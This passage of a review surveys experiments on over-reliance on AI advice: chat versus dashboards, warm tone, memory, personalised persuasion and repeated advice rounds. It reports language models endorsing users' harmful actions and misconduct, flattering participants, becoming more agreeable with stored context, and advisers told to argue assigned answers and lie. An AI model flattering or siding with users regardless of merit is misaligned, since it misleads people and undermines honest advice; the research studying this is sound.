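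| Kept their own right answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 11% |
| Final decisions that were right | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

Explanations increased over-reliance in every format. People who used the dashboard kept their own right answers about half as often as those who saw only the prediction. Neither the scripted chat nor another version that steered people back to the reasons for their first answer differed reliably from the dashboard. People who used the language-model chat kept their right answers 11% of the time, reliably less than the 29% with the dashboard. Final accuracy hardly changed because the extra mistakes roughly cancelled the extra corrections.

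The comparison with the language-model chat is less certain than the others because He and colleagues added that group as a follow-up that was not in their preregistered plan. The AI was also wrong in only about three of the ten cases, so each person had few chances to resist a wrong prediction. People who used this chat spent the longest on the study, an average of 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group, but were the worst at naming the details that had driven the AI's predictions. He and colleagues suggest an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a plausible explanation makes people feel they understand something better than they do.

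Investors also accepted bad advice more readily in a chat. In another study, Hildebrand and Bergner offered 154 investors a portfolio that was the opposite of what their answers called for. Cautious investors got one heavy in shares, and adventurous ones got one built to preserve capital. In the friendly chat, 73% accepted the unsuitable portfolio, compared with 40% of those who used the static form. The gap was about the same for cautious and adventurous investors.

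That study had no group with suitable portfolios, so it can't show whether chat made investors less discerning or just more willing to accept any recommendation. The results of a further study fit the second possibility. In it, 309 people received portfolios that did match their answers and decided how much of a virtual sum to invest, knowing that one randomly chosen participant would receive 1% of any profit in real money. Chat users invested 63% of the sum on average, compared with 56% for form users, and 19% of chat users invested everything, compared with 8% of form users. Both studies used the chat with emoticons and acknowledgements, so some of the effect may come from its tone.

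People can also accept wrong answers from a language model without any conversation. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 participants chose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Some participants looked up the figures with an ordinary search engine. Others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in prose but treated every question separately and declined to refer back to earlier ones. Spatharioti and colleagues left out conversation on purpose, so that the two groups would differ mainly in the kind of answer they received.

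In the first four comparisons, people using the language model and people using ordinary search both chose correctly more than 90% of the time, and the language-model users took about half as long. The fifth included a Toyota for which the model tended to give the cargo space with the seats up instead of folded down. Only 47% of the language-model users chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. The two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally, so the language-model users had apparently not noticed the error.

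Search records show that 30 of the 51 people with the language model asked only one question about the last pair. Twenty-three of them got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Most of those 23 had pasted in the question from the instructions. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. The 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate figures, and all of them chose the right car.

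This experiment compares two entire ways of finding an answer. It doesn't isolate the form of the advice, because the search engine led people to correct figures while the model gave many of them a wrong one. A person who searches the web has to open pages, find the numbers and do the division, and may notice along the way that a car has two figures for cargo space. Someone given a finished answer doesn't get that chance, and the tenant would be in a similar position if a chatbot told her she could have her deposit back and she never saw the exceptions in her lease.

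### The label, the wording and the exchange

A chatbot differs from a search page or a human adviser in several ways at once. People know a machine is answering, they can reply to it, and its text has a particular style. Some experiments have changed only one or two of these features.

Amiot, Charoy and Dinet (2023), in *Chatbots as decision aids*, varied who seemed to give the advice. Forty-eight people answered 20 questions about surviving in the wilderness in a messaging app, such as how to tell whether a plant is safe to eat. Half seemed to be messaging a chatbot called COCCO and half a researcher called Hugo, but an experimenter sent the messages for both, following the same script. The assistant contradicted many of the participants' answers, right or wrong, and let them choose again.

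People changed their answers 64% of the time after the chatbot, COCCO, contradicted them and 31% of the time after the human, Hugo, did. When their partner gave no reason, the figures were 50% and 13%. People paired with COCCO also asked for more hints, while those paired with Hugo argued back more, sending him 75 messages that justified an answer, compared with 4 sent to COCCO.

Everyone used the same chat window, so chat itself can't explain this difference. If anything, the result counts against the idea that people comply because an adviser seems human. Hugo had a smiling photograph, varied his phrasing, made small typing errors and took about 12 seconds to reply, whereas COCCO took 2. People may have felt obliged to defend their answers to a person, or assumed that a program would know the facts. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Zhang found no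 detectable effect of labelling the same advice as coming from a chatbot or an expert, but Hugo was presented as a member of the research team, not as an expert on survival.

Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, varied the wording of answers while keeping their label the same. In *Users do not trust recommendations from a large language model ...* (2024), 199 people saw answers to three obscure questions, such as which country exports the most quartz. Some answers came from ChatGPT, and others were website passages that Google had displayed at the top of its search results. Participants knew only that an "AI-assistant" had provided the answers. They could agree with an answer, reject it or decline to respond, and they gained 5 cents for being right and lost 5 for being wrong.

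Neither trust nor reliance was reliably higher for ChatGPT's text. Learning that an answer had been wrong lowered trust by a similar amount for both sources. Trust seemed to fall more for ChatGPT's text between the first and second questions, but the published test statistic is far too small for the reported significance. The study could also have missed a modest difference in reliance, since each person made only three decisions and 23% admitted to looking for answers elsewhere, against the instructions.

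This null result comes from participants who read fixed text that the researchers had prepared and never chatted with a chatbot. The CSIRO researchers point out that asking in one's own words and watching a reply appear might affect trust, and they propose presenting the same content in static and interactive forms. Their result suggests that a language model's prose does not inflate trust by itself, at least in short answers to factual questions. Conversation could still have an effect like the one that Hildebrand and Bergner found.

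### Convenience and the intention to rely

In two studies of factory decisions, people had actual conversations with a modern language model, and neither study found that they were more willing to depend on it. The smaller study was *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026). Its twenty participants, nearly all with a background in computer science, used both a chatbot based on GPT-4o and a commercial dashboard to answer questions about machines in a simulated factory.

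Twelve participants rated the chatbot as more useful, two preferred the dashboard, and the rest saw no difference. When speed mattered, 15 would choose the chatbot and 3 the dashboard. But when they needed to be confident in the answer, 18 would choose the dashboard, 2 would use both, and nobody would choose the chatbot alone. One participant liked that "you don't even need to think about it". Others said they could see the data for themselves on a dashboard, and some asked the chatbot the same question again to see whether its answer would change.

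In the larger study, Figliè and colleagues assigned each of 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries to one interface. After every task, they asked the managers how likely they would be to act solely on the information the interface had given them. The answers did not differ reliably between the chatbot and the dashboard, although the work felt easier with the chatbot. There was also no reliable difference when the question assumed a second opinion from a colleague. The managers were more willing to rely on the chatbot than on the dashboard only if they could first check its output with another analytical tool.

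Their performance gives little sign that the chatbot's advice misled them or helped them much. On the easiest task, chatbot users scored 93% and took 81 seconds, compared with 86% and 118 seconds for dashboard users. On the hardest, chatbot users scored 47%, compared with 50% for dashboard users, and were no longer faster. Figliè and colleagues did not plant wrong answers, so low scores on the hard task could reflect the chatbot's mistakes, the managers' own reasoning or the scoring, which accepted only some reasonable solutions.

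### Why the newer results look cooler

Sorting the results by outcome makes the disagreement between older and newer studies look smaller.

| Outcome | Evidence that chat raises it | Evidence of no rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Gupta and colleagues; Hildebrand and Bergner | He and colleagues, chat against dashboard |
| Intention to rely | Figliè and colleagues, managers, if they can check with another tool | Figliè and colleagues, managers, relying on it alone; Figliè and colleagues, students, when confidence matters |
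| Acting on advice or checking less | Gupta and colleagues; Hildebrand and Bergner | He and colleagues, overall rate of switching to the AI's answer |
| Accepting wrong advice | Gupta and colleagues; Hildebrand and Bergner; He and colleagues, language-model chat | He and colleagues, scripted chat |

Users may have grown used to chat, which could explain the less favorable results. A bot that answered in sentences was more of a novelty in 2020 than in 2026, and people who have since caught chatbots in mistakes may be less impressed. Figliè and colleagues mention that their computer science students probably knew chatbots and their limits well. They also cite a 2024 study by Liu, Rietz and Maedche in which the early advantages of a conversational interface over a graphical one shrank as people repeated the task. But that result concerned performance, such as speed, rather than how much people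 believed what they read.

If habituation were the main reason, the effect of chat on behaviour should have faded along with its effect on questionnaires. The loan experiment, published in 2025, is evidence against this because its most modern chat produced the most over-reliance. That evidence is not decisive, since participants rated their familiarity at only 2.7 out of 5 on average and may not have been used to such systems yet. The later studies show a weaker effect on trust and intentions, but they do not show that the effect faded in general, because no 2026 study in this group measured how often people accepted wrong advice.

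Differences in what researchers measured explain more of the pattern. The large gains in trust came from questionnaires about usability or warmth and disappeared in one about reliability and predictability. Intentions can also differ from behaviour in the same people. The students in the factory study often used the chatbot's answers to finish a task while telling the interviewer that they doubted them. From the submissions alone, the researchers might have concluded that the students relied heavily on the chatbot. Figliè and colleagues contrast their results with a 2024 study by Spatola, in which chatbots that gave direct answers increased actual reliance, especially under time pressure.

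The alternatives to chat also differed in quality. Gupta's participants rated the web form poorly even when it worked, so a chatbot could easily do better. The factory dashboards showed the data behind a decision, which gave people a good reason to prefer them when they needed to be sure. The managers also had experience answering for decisions at work, while students choosing an imaginary flat had less reason to worry about defending their choice.

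None of these experiments separates growing familiarity from changes in tasks and measures. The study of managers came closest, because Figliè and colleagues asked beforehand how often people used dashboards and chatbots and how well they could use them. They combined the answers into an index:

relative familiarity = (dashboard score − chatbot score) / (dashboard score + chatbot score)

Someone who scores 6 for dashboards and 10 for chatbots gets −4/16, or −0.25, which means leaning towards chatbots. The researchers used this index to make the two groups similar, so a difference in familiarity is unlikely to explain their results. But balancing the groups doesn't show whether chat has less effect on people who know it well, which would require comparing the interface's effect on familiar and unfamiliar users. In another study, He and colleagues adjusted their analysis of trust for familiarity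 but didn't report this comparison either.

Even with the data, 134 people would be too few for a clear answer. If half the managers were familiar with chatbots and half were not, the margin of error for the difference in chat's effect between the two halves would be about twice as wide as the margin for its effect in the whole group. A large enough experiment could give new and experienced chatbot users the same advice, some of it wrong, in either a chat or a static page, and record their trust and final decisions. Jones and colleagues provide part of such a design by comparing a conversation with a one-line hint over repeated rounds of advice.

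## Experiments on warm and agreeable replies

In Hildebrand and Bergner's study of robo-advisers, a chat format raised investors' trust, and emoticons and short acknowledgements raised it further. Later experiments vary friendliness by itself, and some also vary whether the chatbot takes the user's side. Friendliness and agreement are easy to confuse with familiarity, because a chatbot that someone has used for a year may also sound friendly and usually agree with them.

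Warmth, agreement and familiarity can each occur without the others. If a tenant hopes to hear that her landlord must return her deposit, "I'm so sorry, but he can probably keep your deposit" is warm but unwelcome, while "Correct, he must return it" is curt but takes her side. She could get either reply from a chatbot she has used for a year or from one she first opened this morning.

Familiarity, warmth and agreement can each raise trust without making the answers better. A familiar chatbot has a long record, but the user may have missed many of its errors. Warm replies suggest good intentions, but good intentions don't guarantee knowledge of a subject such as housing law. Agreement can mislead people further, because they judge an answer partly by whether it fits what they already think.

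Suppose a user's first guesses on yes-or-no questions are right 60% of the time. A chatbot that always endorses her guess is also right 60% of the time, so its advice doesn't make her more accurate. A second chatbot works out its own answers and is right 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to hers. She and the second chatbot are both right on 48% of questions (0.6 × 0.8) and both wrong on 8% (0.4 × 0.2), so they agree on 56%. If she never learns the correct answers and judges each chatbot by how often it agrees with her, she will score the first at 100% and the second, more accurate one at 56%.

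### How often models take the user's side

Most earlier research on sycophancy looked at whether models agree with factual claims. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied what they call social sycophancy, which is approval of the user's actions, views or self-image. A model can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, for example by telling someone who thinks they did something wrong that they did what was right for them.

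Cheng and colleagues gave 11 language models three collections of text. The first had 3,027 requests for personal advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all of them cases in which the forum had ruled against the poster. The third had 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as faking a supervisor's signature. The main measure counts only replies that clearly take a position:

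action endorsement rate = approving replies / (approving replies + disapproving replies)

On the requests for advice, the rate was 39% for the human answers and averaged about 87% for the models, more than twice as high. Cheng and colleagues describe the models' rate as "48% higher", but the gap is 48 percentage points.

The measure leaves out replies that took no clear side, which made up more than half of every model's replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier preprint, gives the counts. When all replies are included, humans explicitly approved in 12% of theirs, OpenAI's GPT-4o in 19% and its successor GPT-5 in 39%. Most models still approved more often than people did, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether replies that took no clear side are counted.

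The models sided with the poster in 51% of the forum posts. The human figure was 0% because the researchers had picked only posts where the human verdict went against the poster. The models endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek's model. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, so the rates for current models could be quite different.

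### What agreement did to people's judgement

Three experiments with 2,405 people tested the effects of such replies. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In one of these conflicts, the writer shares news of a pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. Participants then read a reply that either defended or criticized what they had done. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers instructed one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified.

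The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were after agreeing replies than after disagreeing ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| | First experiment, imagined conflict | Second experiment, imagined conflict | Third experiment, own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the conflict. About 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

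These differences combine the effects of approval and disapproval, because no group received a neutral reply. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, the disagreeing model also criticized users regardless of what they had done, and nobody established who was at fault, so some participants may have felt guiltier than they should have. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of misjudgement, since many Reddit readers had already judged that the poster was at fault, although they could be wrong too.

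In the first and third experiments, people who received replies that agreed with them rated the AI's capability 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it for similar questions. In the second experiment, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI had, but agreement changed both groups' judgement of the conflict about equally.

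Many participants may not have noticed the flattery. In Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the agreeing and disagreeing models as equally objective. The models' replies rarely included outright statements that the user was right. One person asked about having pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The reply began, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire", then described the deception as a way to understand the relationship.

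The first experiment varied tone separately from agreement, so some participants read friendly criticism and others read approval in a neutral tone. Tone had no detectable effect on whether participants felt they were in the right or wanted to make amends. But it did change how agreement affected their trust in the AI's integrity. Agreement raised this trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the tone was neutral. When the tone was friendly, the estimated gain was about zero (0.61 − 0.63), perhaps because a friendly critic already seems to mean well.

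Cheng and colleagues also asked how often participants used AI and how many models they had used. Neither reliably changed the effects of agreement on judgement, trust or willingness to use the AI again. Agreement apparently swayed people whether or not they had a long history with chatbots. But a study large enough to measure an average effect can easily miss a modest difference between frequent and occasional users.

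### Warmth when people can check the facts

Participants in Cheng's experiments couldn't look up who was right, but those in the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues could look up the answers. The researchers also varied the chatbot's warmth. About half the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the rest used one that gave the same answers with emojis, praise ("Amazing question!") and a cheerful offer to explore the topic further.

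When the chatbot was wrong, participants had about twice the odds of agreeing with it if it was warm (p = 0.03). Yazan and colleagues see this as evidence that warmth adds to over-reliance. But when the chatbot was right, the estimated effect was nearly as large (1.9 times the odds) and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The experiment therefore doesn't show that warmth matters more for wrong answers. Warmth may have made people slightly more likely to agree with any answer, but that effect could also be chance (p = 0.08 for all answers combined).

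Warmth had no detectable effect on how many questions people got right, even when the chatbot was wrong. Warmth could affect agreement without affecting accuracy because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Yazan and colleagues call warmth's influence indirect because it showed up in agreement and not in accuracy, but they didn't test whether warmth leads to errors through agreement.

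Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Checking depended mostly on the person, with 82 participants opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open one. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it".

Checking the chatbot's advice on ordinary websites did not predict more correct answers. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people took a single matching source as confirmation of what the chatbot had told them. Participants who generally consulted other AI tools got more questions right, but they did no better on the questions for which they consulted those tools more than usual. The advantage may therefore come from the kind of person who seeks a second opinion rather than from the second opinion itself.

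Participants rated the neutral chatbot 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7. Because even the neutral chatbot seemed fairly warm, a cold one might have produced a larger difference. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided what to believe, and four of them considered it a bad sign.

### An assistant that argued against experts

A second experiment by the same researchers found no effect of warmth on decisions. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) asked 407 people in the United Kingdom about flood barriers for a fictional city. Experts had recommended a budget to cover the project's risks, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants approved or rejected the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100, both before and after chatting with an AI assistant.

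The assistant argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same counterarguments with everyone, in either a neutral or a warm tone. For half the participants, it also explained the counterarguments with analogies from their jobs, studies or hobbies.

In each of the four groups, 38–44% of participants switched from approving the budget to rejecting it. More than half of those who had first approved it switched, compared with fewer than 10% of those who had first rejected it. Neither warmth nor the personal analogies had a detectable effect on these decisions.

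Confidence in the experts fell most after a chat with an assistant that was neutral and used no personal analogies. The fall was about 7 points smaller when the assistant was warm or used analogies, but not both. When it did both, the fall was about as large as with the neutral assistant without analogies. The researchers suggest that people may have seen the praise and personal references as attempts to persuade, or that the analogies may have diluted the arguments, but they tested neither explanation.

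The high rate of switching doesn't show how much people deferred to AI as such. The assistant spoke last and answered questions, while the experts couldn't respond. The study had no comparison group that heard the same arguments from a person, and none that reconsidered without hearing any arguments. Some participants may have found the counterarguments convincing. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the switches count as reliance but not as over-reliance.

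People who used chatbots more often trusted the assistant more, but frequency of use did not reliably predict whether they followed its advice. In Kaur's survey experiment, familiarity similarly raised trust without a detectable rise in over-reliance. In the flood experiment, people who trusted the assistant's competence more were more likely to follow its advice. Frequent use might therefore increase reliance by increasing trust, but the researchers measured trust after the decision, so following the advice may have led people to rate the assistant more highly.

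Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI higher thought the assistant less competent, yet they were more likely to follow it. In the fact-checking experiment, people with higher self-ratings of this kind gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong. The two findings are compatible, because following the assistant about the flood budget wasn't a mistake. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who know the jargon may overrate their ability to judge an AI's arguments, or that they may use its advice strategically without thinking highly of it.

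### Matching a user's personality or circumstances

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, compared two ways of tailoring advice other than personal analogies in a preregistered experiment with 240 people. Participants ranked three unnamed pharmaceutical stocks as long-term investments, discussed them with an AI and ranked them again. The researchers had chosen the stocks so that several rankings were defensible, and had assigned the AI one of those rankings to argue for.

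Style-based personalization matched the AI's communication style to the participant's personality. Context-based personalization adapted the framing and emphasis of the AI's arguments to the participant's demographics and values. The recommended ranking and the evidence for it stayed the same.

With context-based personalization, 59% of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35% without it. The odds of a larger move toward the AI's ranking roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.4 times). Matching the participant's personality had no reliable effect on rankings.

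Neither kind of personalization detectably changed ratings of the AI's correctness, trustworthiness, intelligence or likeability, or participants' willingness to return. But people who received context-based personalization reported feeling more influenced. Measuring only trust would have missed the effect on their decisions.

This result seems to conflict with the flood experiment, in which tailoring did not affect decisions. One likely reason is that the flood experiment tailored analogies to people's hobbies, which are irrelevant to a flood budget, while this one tailored advice to investors' values, which help determine how much risk to accept. A ranking of three stocks can also show smaller changes of mind than a choice between approving and rejecting.

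The comparison suggests that the information a chatbot has about a user may influence decisions more than how friendly it sounds. If the tenant had once mentioned that the deposit equaled a month's pay, the chatbot could tailor its advice to that. This might make the advice more relevant or merely more persuasive, and Rahman and colleagues can't tell which because their task had no single correct ranking.

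### Whether memory makes models more agreeable

Over a year of use, a chatbot can also accumulate information about the user, since many chatbots now store details from earlier conversations. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested whether such context makes models more agreeable. They collected two weeks of interactions from 38 users and compared models' replies with and without that context.

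Models generally agreed with users more when they had the context, though the change depended on the model and the type of context. Agreement increased most with memory profiles, which record what a system has learned about a user. Jain and colleagues also found that models mirrored users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately from the conversations.

*Recalling Too Well* (2026) examines three popular memory systems, which extract short notes from old conversations, retrieve the ones that seem relevant and add them to the text the model receives in a new conversation. The results suggest that this can also increase sycophancy. For example, a note that the tenant thinks her landlord is dishonest might bias a later answer about the lease in her favour, even though the lease hasn't changed.

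Both studies directly test how models behave when they have more information about a user, but not whether people trust or follow the more agreeable answers. Two weeks of context from 38 people is also a small sample of chatbot use, and it can't show whether agreement keeps growing over a year.

### A possible loop between agreement and familiarity

Agreement and familiarity could reinforce each other. A user might trust a chatbot more because it agrees with them, and so come back to it. Each visit would make the chatbot more familiar and add to its memory of the user, and that memory may make it more agreeable still. Researchers have tested only parts of this loop.

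| Link in the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Agreement raises trust and the stated wish to return | Tested in single sessions by Cheng and colleagues |
| People who say they would return do return | Inferred |
| More visits raise trust | Frequent users report more trust in both experiments by Yazan and colleagues, but nobody assigned them to use chatbots more |
| More trust leads people to accept more wrong answers | A correlation in the fact-checking experiment by Yazan and colleagues, who measured trust afterwards |
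| More stored context makes models more agreeable | Tested on models by Jain and colleagues |

Even the first link is less certain than it looks, because although the title of Cheng's paper refers to dependence, participants only rated how likely they were to use the AI again, and nobody recorded whether they did. The comparison was also with an AI that told participants they were in the wrong, so their answers may reflect a wish to avoid criticism more than an attraction to praise. They might have been just as willing to return to an adviser that was neither flattering nor harsh.

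The loop could also weaken with use. People tend to lose trust in a confidant whose praise turns out to be insincere, and a regular user has more chances than someone in a single session to notice that a chatbot approves of nearly everything. Jones and colleagues include flattery among the persuasion strategies in their experiment with repeated advice, which gives participants more opportunity to recognize it as insincere.

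Cheng and colleagues describe another feedback loop, this one involving developers. Companies train models partly on users' ratings, and participants rated replies that agreed with them 9–15% higher in quality, so training may make models more agreeable. The experiments didn't test this. A more agreeable model would affect new users as well as regular ones, so the public could rely on chatbots more each year even if no individual's reliance grew with experience.

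## Experiments with repeated rounds of advice

A session with a single piece of advice can't show whether trust grows or fades as people get to know an adviser. Zhang's students gave advice more weight over at least 20 questions when the adviser had been right more often so far, but they all had the same adviser. Jones and colleagues randomly gave people advisers that were always right, right half the time or always wrong, then measured how well each adviser could still persuade them.

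### Five conversations with an adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question was whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a canoe into the pool. It falls. Many of the correct answers are counterintuitive, and participants got about half the questions right, as they would have by guessing.

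Each participant then discussed five of these questions with an adviser in a messaging window and answered them again. In most of the study, the adviser was a language model. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" who might be wrong. Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged just over one minute.

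The first four rounds established the adviser's track record. In the first two experiments, these rounds covered two questions that the participant had confidently got right and two they had confidently got wrong. An adviser that was always right confirmed the two right answers and corrected the two wrong ones, while an adviser that was always wrong endorsed the wrong answers and disputed the right ones. Both agreed with the participant half the time, so participants couldn't tell a good adviser from a bad one by how often it agreed with them.

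In the fifth round, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The main result is the share of participants who then switched to its answer.

### With and without the correct answers

The first two experiments used psychology students at an American university. The 123 students in the first learned the correct answer after every conversation, while the 128 in the second never did. A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint. The fourth compared a language model with human advisers. The table shows how many participants switched in the fifth round, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

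| Experiment | Always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsure participants, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. Unsure participants, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. Confident participants, conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3. Confident participants, conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3. Confident participants, hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
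| 3. Confident participants, hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4. Confident participants, language model, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4. Confident participants, human adviser, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one that the student had answered with low confidence, averaging about 20%. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of such students would have switched answers by chance. When students received feedback, the adviser's track record made a large difference, though even an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students. Students who had that adviser rated their willingness to follow it in real life at 2.5 out of 7, so many of them followed advice from a source they said they wouldn't rely on. Without feedback, the track record made no difference.

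The third experiment was a harder test, because the fifth question was the one that the student had most confidently got right, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser therefore always argued for a wrong answer, and everyone who switched was over-relying on it. With feedback, 67% of students gave up their right answer when the adviser had a perfect record, compared with 21% when it had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. That difference was not significant (p = 0.35), and with about 50 students in each group, its margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. A modest advantage for the better adviser could therefore have gone undetected, but not one close to the 46-point gap seen with feedback.

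The hint read "The correct answer is", followed by the adviser's choice, and gave no reasons. It persuaded 17% of students, compared with 42% for conversation. Conversations added both turn-taking and arguments, so this comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. With feedback, a good record multiplied the odds of persuasion by about five for hints and eight for conversations, but the experiment couldn't distinguish those two effects. Jones and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people learn whether an adviser's answer is worth following, and that conversation adds persuasive power without building any special trust over the rounds.

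### Language models and human advisers

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 adults online. Of these, 263 made decisions and the other 123 acted as advisers, each arguing for an assigned answer as the language model did. Everyone who made decisions received feedback. Over all five rounds, people ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time, including rounds in which the adviser agreed with them from the start. When the person and the adviser disagreed in the first round, the language model persuaded 83% of people and the human advisers persuaded 50%.

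A good record helped only the language model. People may expect machines to be more consistent than people, which would make a machine's past answers a better guide to its next one. Another possible reason is that the human advisers explained their answers badly. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. One of them wrote that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Their messages were also about a quarter as long as the model's. The advisers were ordinary participants who knew no more about the puzzles than the people they advised, so the result doesn't suggest that a chatbot would persuade the tenant more than a housing lawyer would.

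People can also prefer a language model's advice to a person's without acting on it more. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to donate after talking to a language model, another person or nobody. They preferred the model as an adviser, but donations did not differ among the three groups. Both kinds of adviser recommended almost the same amount, about £36 on average, which helps explain why they had similar effects, but not why people who received no advice gave about as much. Perhaps people defer less to advice on how to spend their money than to advice on physics puzzles.

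### Does trust start high and then fall?

Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary of the adviser at first and to defer to it once it had proved accurate. They concluded instead that trust in language models "appears to start high and is lost rather than gained". They give three main reasons. Persuasion was already high in the first round, before the adviser had any record. Persuasion stayed flat over the rounds when students received no feedback. In the fourth experiment, which directly tested whether trust grows, a perfect record raised the language model's success only from 83% to 90%, which was not a significant change.

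This last comparison is somewhat unfair because the adviser was arguing for the right answer in about 80% of the first-round disagreements but in only half of the fifth-round ones, and right answers are easier to defend. Jones and colleagues therefore also used a different baseline, the first round with the adviser that was right half the time, in which the language model persuaded 74%. By the fifth round, the figure was 90% for an adviser with a perfect record and 55% for one with a mixed record. Trust seems to have risen with the perfect record by about as much as it fell with the mixed one. The evidence for the rise is weak, though, because the comparison was unplanned (p = 0.04) and the result was less clear when all first rounds were the baseline (p = 0.10).

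The third experiment gives a stronger reason to think that trust can be gained as well as lost. Among students with an accurate adviser, 67% of those who learned that it had been right switched, compared with 38% of those who received no feedback. By a rough calculation from the group sizes, this gap of about 29 points is three times its standard error. Learning that an adviser had a bad record lowered reliance by about 27 points. The first two experiments left little room for feedback to raise reliance, because around 90% of students switched even without it.

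Reliance also rose during the first four rounds in some groups. With feedback, the accurate adviser's success in disagreements rose from 80% to 95% in the first experiment and from 74% to 90% in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant. The steepest rise, from 65% to 100%, was among students in the third experiment who had an accurate adviser and no feedback. But the 100% comes from only 18 disagreements, and success fell to 38% in the fifth round, when the adviser began defending a wrong answer on the question students were surest about. This group may have been getting better at recognising good arguments, or the rise may be a fluke.

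High persuasion in the first round isn't necessarily a sign of high trust either. Among students who received feedback, conversation persuaded 61–74% in first-round disagreements, and the hint only about 30%. Neither adviser had a track record yet, and the hint was labeled "LLM Assistant", so if students had trusted AI from the start, the hint should have worked much better. Much of the high starting level seems to come from what the adviser said in the conversation.

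Some of that may have been due to flattery. Language models complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning in about a third of conversations, and the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when the opening message did so. Flattery was not assigned at random, so the models may have flattered people who were already starting to agree. Flattery was clearly not essential, because GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, was still very persuasive despite using it less. On matched questions, it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

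### How the results fit a model of learning

The model of a user who starts out expecting 75% accuracy (three good experiences and one bad) also gives predictions for these experiments. If the user gets no feedback, the predictions depend on whether the user ignores unconfirmed answers or counts them as correct.

| First four rounds | Expected accuracy if unconfirmed answers are left out | Expected accuracy if they pass as right | Students persuaded by conversation in the third experiment |
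|---|---|---|---|
| Four right, with feedback | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| Four right, no feedback | 75% | 88% | 38% |
| Four wrong, no feedback | 75% | 88% | 48% |
| Four wrong, with feedback | 38% | 38% | 21% |

Persuasion rates aren't estimates of accuracy, so only the order of the rows can be compared. The rate for students without feedback falls between the rates for the two groups with feedback, as expected if people leave unconfirmed answers out when judging the adviser. If people had counted those answers as successes, the students without feedback would have relied on the adviser about as much as those who saw a perfect record. The flat trend in the second experiment also suggests that people leave unconfirmed answers out, although persuasion there was already too high to rise much further.

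Over five rounds, then, people didn't lose trust in a bad adviser when they couldn't see its errors, but they didn't come to trust it more either. The tenant never checked many of the answers she got during her year with the chatbot. If she responds to them as these students seem to have done, those answers haven't changed her trust much, and only the ones she could check, such as the spreadsheet formulas, have.

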